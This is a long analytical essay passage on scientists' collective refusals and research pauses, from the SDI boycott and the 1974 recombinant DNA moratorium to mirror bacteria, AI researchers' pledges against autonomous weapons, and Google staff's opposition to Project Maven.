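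The boycott's share in the cuts is difficult to isolate. Scribner mentions SDI's declining technical credibility and anger in Congress at the way the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Other scientists were protesting too. In June 1986 more than 1,600 people from government and industrial laboratories sent Congress *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which urged it to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not promise to refuse anything, because laboratory staff seldom choose who pays for their work and a pledge might have meant resigning. But their letter may well have been better testimony than the pledge, because some of them worked on SDI, so they knew more about it than most professors did and had more to lose by criticising it.

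One piece of evidence that the boycott mattered comes from an opponent, General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI. In autumn 1985 he dismissed SDI's critics as a few diehards. A year later he admitted that the campaign for signatures was having a lot of impact, and that many of those signing were people he would have liked on his side. The general public was harder to persuade. In polls, the share of Americans who thought a missile defence could work fell from 62 per cent in January 1985 to 58 per cent in November, after the boycott had spread across the country.

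In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles in flight. It came too late to explain the cut for fiscal 1987, which had begun the previous October, but it probably strengthened the case for later ones. According to Physics Today (1987), The New York Times reported the study's main finding on its front page, that a decade or more of intensive research would be needed just to learn whether such weapons were possible. This judgement was more cautious than the pledge's, and its credibility didn't depend on anyone refusing money.

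The end of the Cold War explains when SDI ended much better than the boycott does. Congress kept giving SDI several billion dollars a year. The Soviet Union, whose missiles the shield was meant to stop, broke up in 1991, and in May 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI organisation and turned it mainly to defences against shorter-range missiles. The boycott had lost its momentum long before then. In 1987 Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge at MIT, saw little value in pushing it further because few people were left to ask.

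The signatories were right that nobody would build Reagan's shield in the foreseeable future. Their refusal to help probably did not cause that failure, since the boycott hardly affected the laboratories and companies that did most of the work, and they did not produce the shield either. If the boycott had caused it, the correct prediction would be weaker evidence that the signatories had judged the technology well.

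## Biologists' pauses, from recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments until somebody knew how dangerous they were. The biologists named only a few experiments and expected to resume them, so they were asking for less than the physicists who boycotted missile defence a decade later. Their colleagues complied, but biologists' later attempts to hold back work on influenza and human embryos have been less successful. Since 2024 many biologists have also agreed not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

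### Recombinant DNA and the letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different organisms. Some enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences, and others join the pieces. A biologist can use these enzymes to cut out a frog gene and attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the frog gene too. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California did this in 1973.

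Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already given up a similar experiment. He had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg asked other experts, none of whom could rule this out, and shelved the last step.

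Two years later many more laboratories were about to acquire the technique. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. His group published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* in July 1974. The signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked biologists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, if such bacteria did not already have it. The other was joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to consider carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

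They also proposed a way to end the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, would write safety guidelines, and scientists from many countries would meet early the next year. A biologist who put off an experiment therefore knew roughly when colleagues would reconsider the pause.

### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The historian Luis Campos, interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though biologists often remember it as a model of self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Watson, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, now wanted the restrictions lifted. According to Campos, the participants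 began working on rules only after lawyers at the meeting had mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

The participants decided to replace the pause with containment, with stricter measures for more dangerous experiments. Containment was partly physical, such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and partly biological, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do even with the best containment available. NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as researchers gained experience and saw no sign of the harm that Berg's group had feared.

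The guidelines that replaced the strict pause after about seven months have lasted half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

### Why biologists complied

Berg later recalled that scientists observed the pause everywhere. It could easily cover the whole field because only a few dozen laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The laboratories also depended on one another for enzymes and plasmids. A biologist who ignored the letter would have had trouble hiding the work and could hardly have published the results.

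NIH paid for most American recombinant DNA research, so a biologist who defied it risked losing a laboratory as well as a reputation. Britain's Medical Research Council also told its own laboratories to stop. NIH's control of funding remained useful after guidelines replaced the pause. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, breached the guidelines by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In a field without a dominant funder, it would have had little reason to start again.

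Biologists also gave up very little by pausing. They could go on with most of their research, and anyone who cheated would have gained a few months at most. Many probably expected Congress to impose something worse if they did nothing. And because Berg's group had tied the pause to a meeting and a set of guidelines, scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated could accept the pause without conceding the argument. Calls to pause AI have mostly lacked this advantage.

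### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, partly because they doubted the meeting could agree on anything if it took up both. This made agreement easier, but it also let scientists decide which of the public's worries the meeting would consider. Campos points out that the participants hardly discussed whom the technology would affect.

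In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that people other than scientists could help make these decisions. The city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city, home to Harvard and MIT, and appointed a panel of residents with no special training to study them. After hearing from scientists on both sides for several months, the panel reached much the same conclusion as the biologists and let the work proceed with a few extra safeguards.

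The most serious gap was in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat's scientists went on to make antibiotic-resistant strains of the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, work very close to the first kind of experiment Berg's group had asked everyone to defer. Western governments knew little about the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet government had also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so the law failed as much as scientists' self-restraint did.

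Berg's group had been trying to prevent accidents, though, and a refusal can help with that even if some laboratories don't join, because each laboratory that takes care removes its own share of the risk. Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission results secret needed everyone's cooperation, and a single French paper defeated it.

### Influenza and edited babies

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In late 2011 the public learned that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In January 2012 they and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work.

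The 2012 pause in research on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible lasted a year. Its signatories led most of the laboratories doing this work, but they still supported the research and wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments write rules. They set no safety standard that the work would have to meet, and during the pause journals published the two ferret studies that had prompted it. In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose, but this did not convince their critics.

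Governments took much longer to decide. American officials suspended funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and restored it in 2017. A policy of 20 July 2026 then prohibited federal funding for making a pathogen more transmissible, or changing which hosts it infects, where the consequences for society could be serious (United States Government, 2026). Microbiologists still object to the funding ban. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

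In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui knew of the opposition but went ahead. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans, and some advised him against it, but none of them warned the public.

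The norm had nearly universal support, but the technique was cheap and widely available, and one determined person with access to a fertility clinic could use it. His colleagues could only condemn him afterwards. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which probably deterred imitators more than the 2015 declaration did.

### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life uses only one form of its most important molecules, with DNA built from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. By itself, it should work like an ordinary bacterium. It could not evolve from one, because evolution proceeds in small steps and these molecules would all have to reverse at once.

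Chemists have made mirror proteins since 1992 and hope to use them as drugs. The enzymes that break down ordinary proteins are the wrong shape to grip mirror ones, so mirror drugs can last much longer in the body. A whole mirror bacterium might be dangerous for the same reason.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes how an infection could develop. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It first detects them with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. It then cuts up their proteins and displays the fragments, a step the body needs to make many of its antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore keep multiplying while the body barely reacted. It could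 not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the warning's signatories think there would be enough of them for it to grow.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried about mirror bacteria at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He told Ornes that he changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, because the body may never start making antibodies against something it has not detected. Plants and other animals have similar weaknesses. Outdoors, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

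All of this is inferred from how separate molecules behave, because nobody can observe a mirror bacterium in an animal or a river without making one. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" fatal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, a weaker claim than some headlines made.

The signatories also rejected containment, the solution that biologists had chosen at Asilomar. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on an artificial nutrient, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily. High-security laboratories also have accidents. The signatories therefore argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary, rather than proposing a moratorium until better containment was ready.

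### Who gave up what

Five years earlier, some of the same people had been enthusiastic. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government funder. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. No immunologist attended. The NSF then awarded $4 million to a group that aimed to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), and public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

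The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and now called Coefficient Giving, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either. By early 2024 a larger group was systematically trying to refute these concerns. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist in the group, told Zimmer (2024) that everyone had tried hard to find a flaw and nobody had succeeded.

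The warning appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with 38 signatories and a 299-page technical report. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, had shared the NSF grant. She and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells, and she told Zimmer, "We're not going to do it". Other signatories had also hoped to make mirror bacteria one day. Glass had worked on ordinary synthetic cells for about 20 years, and felt ill when he realised what others might do with his methods. The signatories still thought research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

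Most of the 38 gave up nothing, because they worked in fields such as immunology and plant biology and were not trying to build mirror cells. The cosmologists who refused missile defence money also gave up nothing. But in the mirror bacteria case the outsiders' expertise was useful, and their arguments about immunity persuaded the few people who did have research to give up.

Adamala says that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells has agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In an article for Think Global Health, members of the group that warned about mirror bacteria say that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating them has stopped. They might not know about a secret project. But making a mirror bacterium would take large investments and major advances, so a lone scientist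 could not do it quietly, the way He Jiankui edited human embryos.

### Funders, academies and governments

In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, participants at an anniversary conference signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. That June, nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where many thought self-regulation would not be enough. Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the institute's ethics committee, said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

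Funders could withhold money as well as sign statements. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced the same decision in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

In early 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium on work aimed directly at creating mirror life. He considered a moratorium "a simple ask". Participants at a US National Academies workshop found that important evidence about the threat was missing, and wanted clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and reconsider.

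The American policy of July 2026 is the strongest measure so far. It classifies the creation of mirror organisms as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which federal agencies may not fund. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance. The ban does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money, and the US government acknowledges that stopping them would require legislation. As of September 2026, no government had banned the research by statute, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

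Events followed much the same order as in the 1970s. Scientists stopped first, and about a year and a half later a funder made the restraint binding. The ban also applies to American scientists who never agreed to abstain, though a later administration could withdraw it.

### The objectors

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. Since 2016 his laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the cell structure that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs far faster than chemists can. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) explained that this work is far from creating a living thing. His group needed almost four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell from its parts.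 Zhu thinks it is premature to restrict research and funding now. He suggests waiting until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from such parts, and thinks there would still be time to write rules after that.

Zhu says that prohibiting dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial, so he is not a defector. The warning's signatories, for their part, did not want new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. He and the signatories disagree about the mirror ribosome. Adamala would stop there because she believes the path from it to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward, whereas Zhu sees a very large gap between the two.

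His checkpoint would be easy to recognise and would protect useful medical research in the meantime. But it relies on scientists noticing in time how close they are, and they have a poor record of doing so. Before 2024, chemists did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. By the time somebody built an ordinary cell, many more people would have the skills to go on to a mirror one.

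Other critics doubt the danger itself. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist at the University of Alberta, points out that some living things already use mirror-image sugars and that the human body has evolved to detect them. A mirror bacterium would carry sugars on its surface, so the immune system might detect it. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that the threat was "about position 382 on my list". Derda's objection is more useful because scientists can test it with separate molecules, without making an organism. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such experiments. The centre's simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

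Critics quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, make a more cynical complaint. They say that biologists have renounced something hypothetical while avoiding the argument over experiments that make existing viruses more dangerous, which scientists can do today. Biologists did give up little by renouncing mirror bacteria. But that is a poor reason to object to the refusal unless it drew attention away from the virus experiments, and the American policy of 2026 covers both those experiments and mirror bacteria.

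### Why abstaining is easier here

Mirror-life researchers had no finished experiment to suppress. Adamala gave up a goal that she might not have reached for decades, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already altered their viruses and their manuscripts were on the way to print when the argument began. No rival was about to create mirror life first, either. Most published estimates put it 10 to 30 years away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still used that range in November 2026. But Cooper and his colleagues thought a decade might be enough with sufficient money and people, and Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted by GMWatch, expects mirror organisms in about five years.

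AI could shorten these times. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, published on the day of the warning, estimated that mirror life was decades away, but its estimate expressly excluded any acceleration from AI. The American policy exempts purely computational research from its ban, even when scientists use it to design new organisms, although the government plans to monitor such research.

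Scientists have had little financial incentive to make mirror bacteria so far. The same post describes the field as minor and not heavily funded, and its members can turn to mirror drugs or ordinary synthetic cells without changing careers. The main medical use does not require a mirror bacterium, since chemists can make the molecules in other ways. Someone who believes the warning would also gain nothing by defecting, because an uncontrollable infection would reach their own country and family. This makes the free-rider problem much milder than usual. The remaining risk is that somebody capable of making the bacteria doesn't believe the warning, or wants the catastrophe.

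The hazard is also unusually easy to define, because a self-replicating organism with reversed molecules either exists or doesn't. Japanese academics, by contrast, never agreed on what made research military, and flu researchers still argue about which experiments are too dangerous. The American officials who wrote the 2026 policy covered the hazard in a six-word footnote. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, has complained about the policy's other definitions. He told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict.

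The definition is harder to settle at an earlier step, the mirror ribosome, which may also be the first step to become profitable. If Zhu or someone else makes one that works, drug companies could use it to produce mirror medicines cheaply, and biologists who want to stop there would be asking those companies to give up a product.

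## Academic AI researchers and weapons work

In 2018 academic AI researchers twice refused to help build autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In April more than 50 of them threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its research centre with an arms company. In July over 2,400 people pledged to have nothing to do with such weapons. Autonomous weapons are harder to separate from other work than mirror bacteria, which biologists could define exactly when they gave them up. The weapons consist largely of parts, such as navigation and object recognition, that researchers also develop for other uses.

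### The threat to boycott KAIST

In October 2017, KAIST agreed to set up an AI defence centre with Hanwha Systems, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. Few people abroad noticed until the following February, when Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would work there on four tasks: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training, and tracking objects. Jun also mentioned armed quadcopters and self-steering missiles as examples of autonomous weapons in general, but some later reports treated them as the centre's own projects.

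There was still good reason for alarm. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, writes that a press release had announced that the centre was joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms, and that Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked of combining AI with existing weapons systems.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. According to Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Walsh waited two weeks for a reply and then proposed a boycott. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), the signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any research project involving it until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They came from 30 countries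 and included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but nobody from a South Korean university signed.

The researchers announced the boycott on 4 April. KAIST replied within hours that it did not intend to develop such weapons (Taipei Times, 2018). The signatories had called off the boycott by 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), so they gave up at most five days of contact with KAIST.

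KAIST also gave up little. Its reply listed the same four tasks that Jun had reported in February, and the university told Park that it would keep working with Hanwha and doing defence research. It added only a promise about human control, a term the letter had not defined. Walsh called this a significant concession but pointed out that nobody had explained how a person could control a submarine that was underwater and out of contact.

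Like the biologists in 1974, the signatories had stated in advance what would end their boycott. The biologists wanted a set of safety guidelines, but Shin could meet Walsh's condition by writing a letter. The signatories could have asked KAIST to publish the contract or let outsiders inspect the work, but KAIST would probably have taken longer to agree, if it had agreed at all. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who signed, told Hsu that the assurance was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself". He said many signatories thought they would have to keep an eye on KAIST.

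The signatories were withholding their own association and prestige, which a university with international ambitions values. The boycott therefore did not need any of the 25 researchers at the centre to join, whereas a refusal to work depends on how many of the relevant researchers take part. That explains how a few dozen people could get an answer in an afternoon. It also left everyone who had been going to do the work free to do it.

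### What happened at KAIST afterwards

KAIST created a subcommittee on AI ethics, as Jun reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018). In June 2018 it also held a public forum on AI ethics, with Walsh as an invited speaker (UnBias, 2018).

KAIST's military work grew at the same time. KAIST's own history lists the founding of the Hanwha centre but no change to its work after the boycott. It also lists an agreement with the navy six weeks after the boycott ended and an army AI centre the following March. In 2019 KAIST announced a seven-year Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center. In 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI, promising the school's students preference for internships and jobs, as Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2023 the army opened a research centre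 on the campus, the first time a South Korean military organisation had set up inside a civilian research institution, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023).

Some of the later projects resemble the original four tasks:

- In 2021 Hanwha Systems and KAIST joined a consortium to develop a swarm of autonomous submarines. Woo, in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'*, reports that the company presented the project as a help to rescuers at sea.
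- In 2023 a sister company opened a laboratory at KAIST for military vehicles that find their own way over rough ground, even when an enemy jams their signals (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*).
- In 2025 Hanwha Systems recruited KAIST and other partners to its defence AI programme, which began with a model for air defence. The company wants such systems to analyse threats and help commanders select weapons (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*).

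None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise. A self-driving vehicle does not choose whom to kill, and a commander who picks from a computer's list of weapons is formally in control. But an autonomous weapon must navigate, recognise objects and rank threats, and once software can do all three, removing the need for human approval may take little further research, which a company or an army could do without KAIST. The signatories do not seem to have published any assessment of whether KAIST kept its promise.

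The signatories had never asked for an end to military research. Walsh thought that clearing minefields was "a perfect job for a robot". In October 2026 South Korea's defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres, where another university is helping to train robots to clear mines, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. KAIST is to support another of the five, for AI agents. The boycott failed by the standard of many Japanese academics, who wanted universities to keep away from the military. The signatories wanted to rule out one kind of weapon, and it is unclear whether they succeeded.

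### The pledge of July 2018

Three months later the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a pledge at a large AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" efforts to develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2018). The pledge counts as a collective refusal because it committed the signatories themselves, unlike a 2015 letter in which thousands of researchers only asked for a ban.

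More than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind and University College London, initially signed the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute (2018)). DeepMind could not bind its parent company, whose military contracts its own staff later contested. The number of signatures has since risen from about 2,400 to 5,218 (Future of Life Institute (2018)). If all the signatories were AI specialists, they would make up between 2 and 23 per cent of the field, depending on which of the estimates Belfield cited is right. The true share is lower because people outside the field also signed, including a British member of parliament.

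Nobody checks whether the signatories keep the pledge. They don't have to report what they work on, and the pledge sets no penalty for breaking it. Most signatories probably gave up nothing by signing, because nobody would have asked them to work on the weapons it covers.

The pledge expressed a view that many researchers held. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 58 per cent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. Of those who opposed others doing this weapons work, three-quarters said they would avoid it themselves. Such opinions could lead to a norm, but enforcing it would require people to notice breaches. An engineer who improves object tracking for a defence company may not know whether a weapon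 will use it, let alone tell colleagues.

The signatories presented their promise as a stopgap until governments passed laws, and they are still waiting for those laws. In November 2026, a week of UN talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, and that seven countries had proposed starting them. The 128 countries in the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blame the United States.

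Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, although armies have not yet deployed them widely. The pledge probably deserves little credit for this limited use. Armies have their own reasons to hesitate over a weapon that might attack the wrong target, and the countries most interested in autonomous weapons employ many engineers who never signed the pledge.

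### Joseph Redmon and his replacements

Joseph Redmon gave up more than most of the signatories. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he led the development of YOLO ("you only look once"), a program first published in 2015 that finds and labels the objects in a picture. Many earlier programs picked out promising regions of an image and then classified each one. YOLO predicts all the objects and their positions in a single pass through a neural network, which made it fast enough for live video. A program like this can help a shop count customers or an army find targets.

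In February 2020 Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. That April Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released YOLOv4, which they reported was about 10 per cent more accurate and 12 per cent faster than Redmon's last version. In June the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5. Neither group had promised to stop, so neither was defecting.

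Two months was too short for anyone to replace Redmon from scratch. Bochkovskiy had been maintaining his own version of Redmon's software for years, so YOLOv4 was probably well under way when Redmon quit. If anything, this strengthens the case for substitution, because capable people were already doing the same work and did not need his help. Redmon also could not withdraw the methods and code he had already published.

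But YOLO was about as easy to continue as research can be, because it was popular, commercially useful and open to anyone who wanted to improve it. A researcher whose methods are secret, or who is one of ten people able to do the work, would be much harder to replace. One resignation also doesn't show what would have happened if Bochkovskiy and a few hundred others had stopped at the same time.

### Military money for basic research

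Redmon acknowledged in his papers that the US Navy's research office had helped pay for YOLO. He was not designing a weapon, and anybody could use the results. Much military funding of universities is like this, which makes it very hard to say what counts as "weapons work". The US Defense Department calls research "basic" when it seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, so a scientist with a grant for basic research can honestly say that she is not working on weapons.

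Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that this label hides a military purpose. Lucy Suchman had also signed the KAIST letter. The three researchers started with 46,175 funding calls from a US government website and kept only the PDF files from the Defense Department, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They made these searchable, grouped calls reissued from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages by theme. The software helped them choose what to read closely, and they did not try to count how often each kind of language appeared.

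Widder and colleagues found that officials writing funding calls often asked for basic research and described its use in war on the same pages. A 2024 fellowship call invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. An army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested using the technology to help aim artillery. Widder and colleagues also noticed a recurring argument, which they call "one small problem," in which officials praise a technique, mention a weakness that would matter on a battlefield, and ask researchers to fix it. In 2018, officials complained in one call of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and in several others forbade applicants to use it. From about 2020, officials wrote as if AI's military use were inevitable, while still listing serious weaknesses.

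Widder and colleagues studied calls for proposals rather than the grants awarded or the weapons that resulted, so their work is good evidence of what the department hopes to get from universities but much weaker evidence of what it gets. An official who wants to fund interesting science also has to justify it to a defence ministry, and may mention artillery mainly for that reason. Scientists can likewise describe work they wanted to do anyway in military terms. Widder and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe researchers and the department as enlisting each other.

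Defenders of the grants reply that the money also produces open civilian science. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department, and its policy normally lets researchers publish the results, although some units do restricted work. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) accepts that defence money for research with only diffuse military benefits is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom. But it warns that autonomous weapons will bring university research much closer to the battlefield, with new results leading quickly and directly to deadlier weapons.

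The reply is correct, since YOLO was open and many people with no interest in war have used it. But openness does not address Redmon's objection, which was to what people did with the program. The freedom to publish that Japan's ATLA programme promises does not address how people use the research either.

Universities that take military money have also defined weapons research narrowly. In a debate about funding at Carnegie Mellon's school of computer science, "non-weapons" research included Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, because the university itself had not mounted any weapons on it. KAIST could use the same argument to defend its self-driving vehicles.

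Refusing all military money would avoid such arguments, and individuals can manage it. Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan and another signatory of the KAIST letter, accepts no military funding. Such a refusal would be ruinously expensive for a department like Carnegie Mellon's, and the Pentagon might hardly notice at first. In 2022 basic and applied research together received less than 10 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development budget, and basic research alone received less than 2.5 per cent. Losing basic research might hurt the military more in the long run, since later weapons draw on earlier science, but the military could still read whatever academics published with civilian grants.

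## Staff of AI companies and military contracts

Employees of an AI company who object to a military contract have to persuade their employer to drop it, or leave. Google's staff succeeded in 2018, when the company gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2026 they could not stop Google from agreeing to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Earlier that year, the management of Anthropic, a rival company, had refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for two purposes. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to Anthropic's competitors.

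### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software for picking out vehicles and other objects. Employees described a surveillance system that used "Wide Area Motion Imagery", footage covering a large area at once, according to CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*. Google said the software only flagged images for a person to review and was not for offensive use. This did not satisfy the critics, because an analyst who uses the software to locate a truck can pass that location to someone planning a strike.

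The news site Gizmodo made Google's role in Maven public in March 2018. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

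In May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. More than 90 academics published a letter supporting the staff. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports that Lucy Suchman helped write the letter. Over a thousand researchers eventually signed it.

Google gave way in June, when the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces in other areas. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

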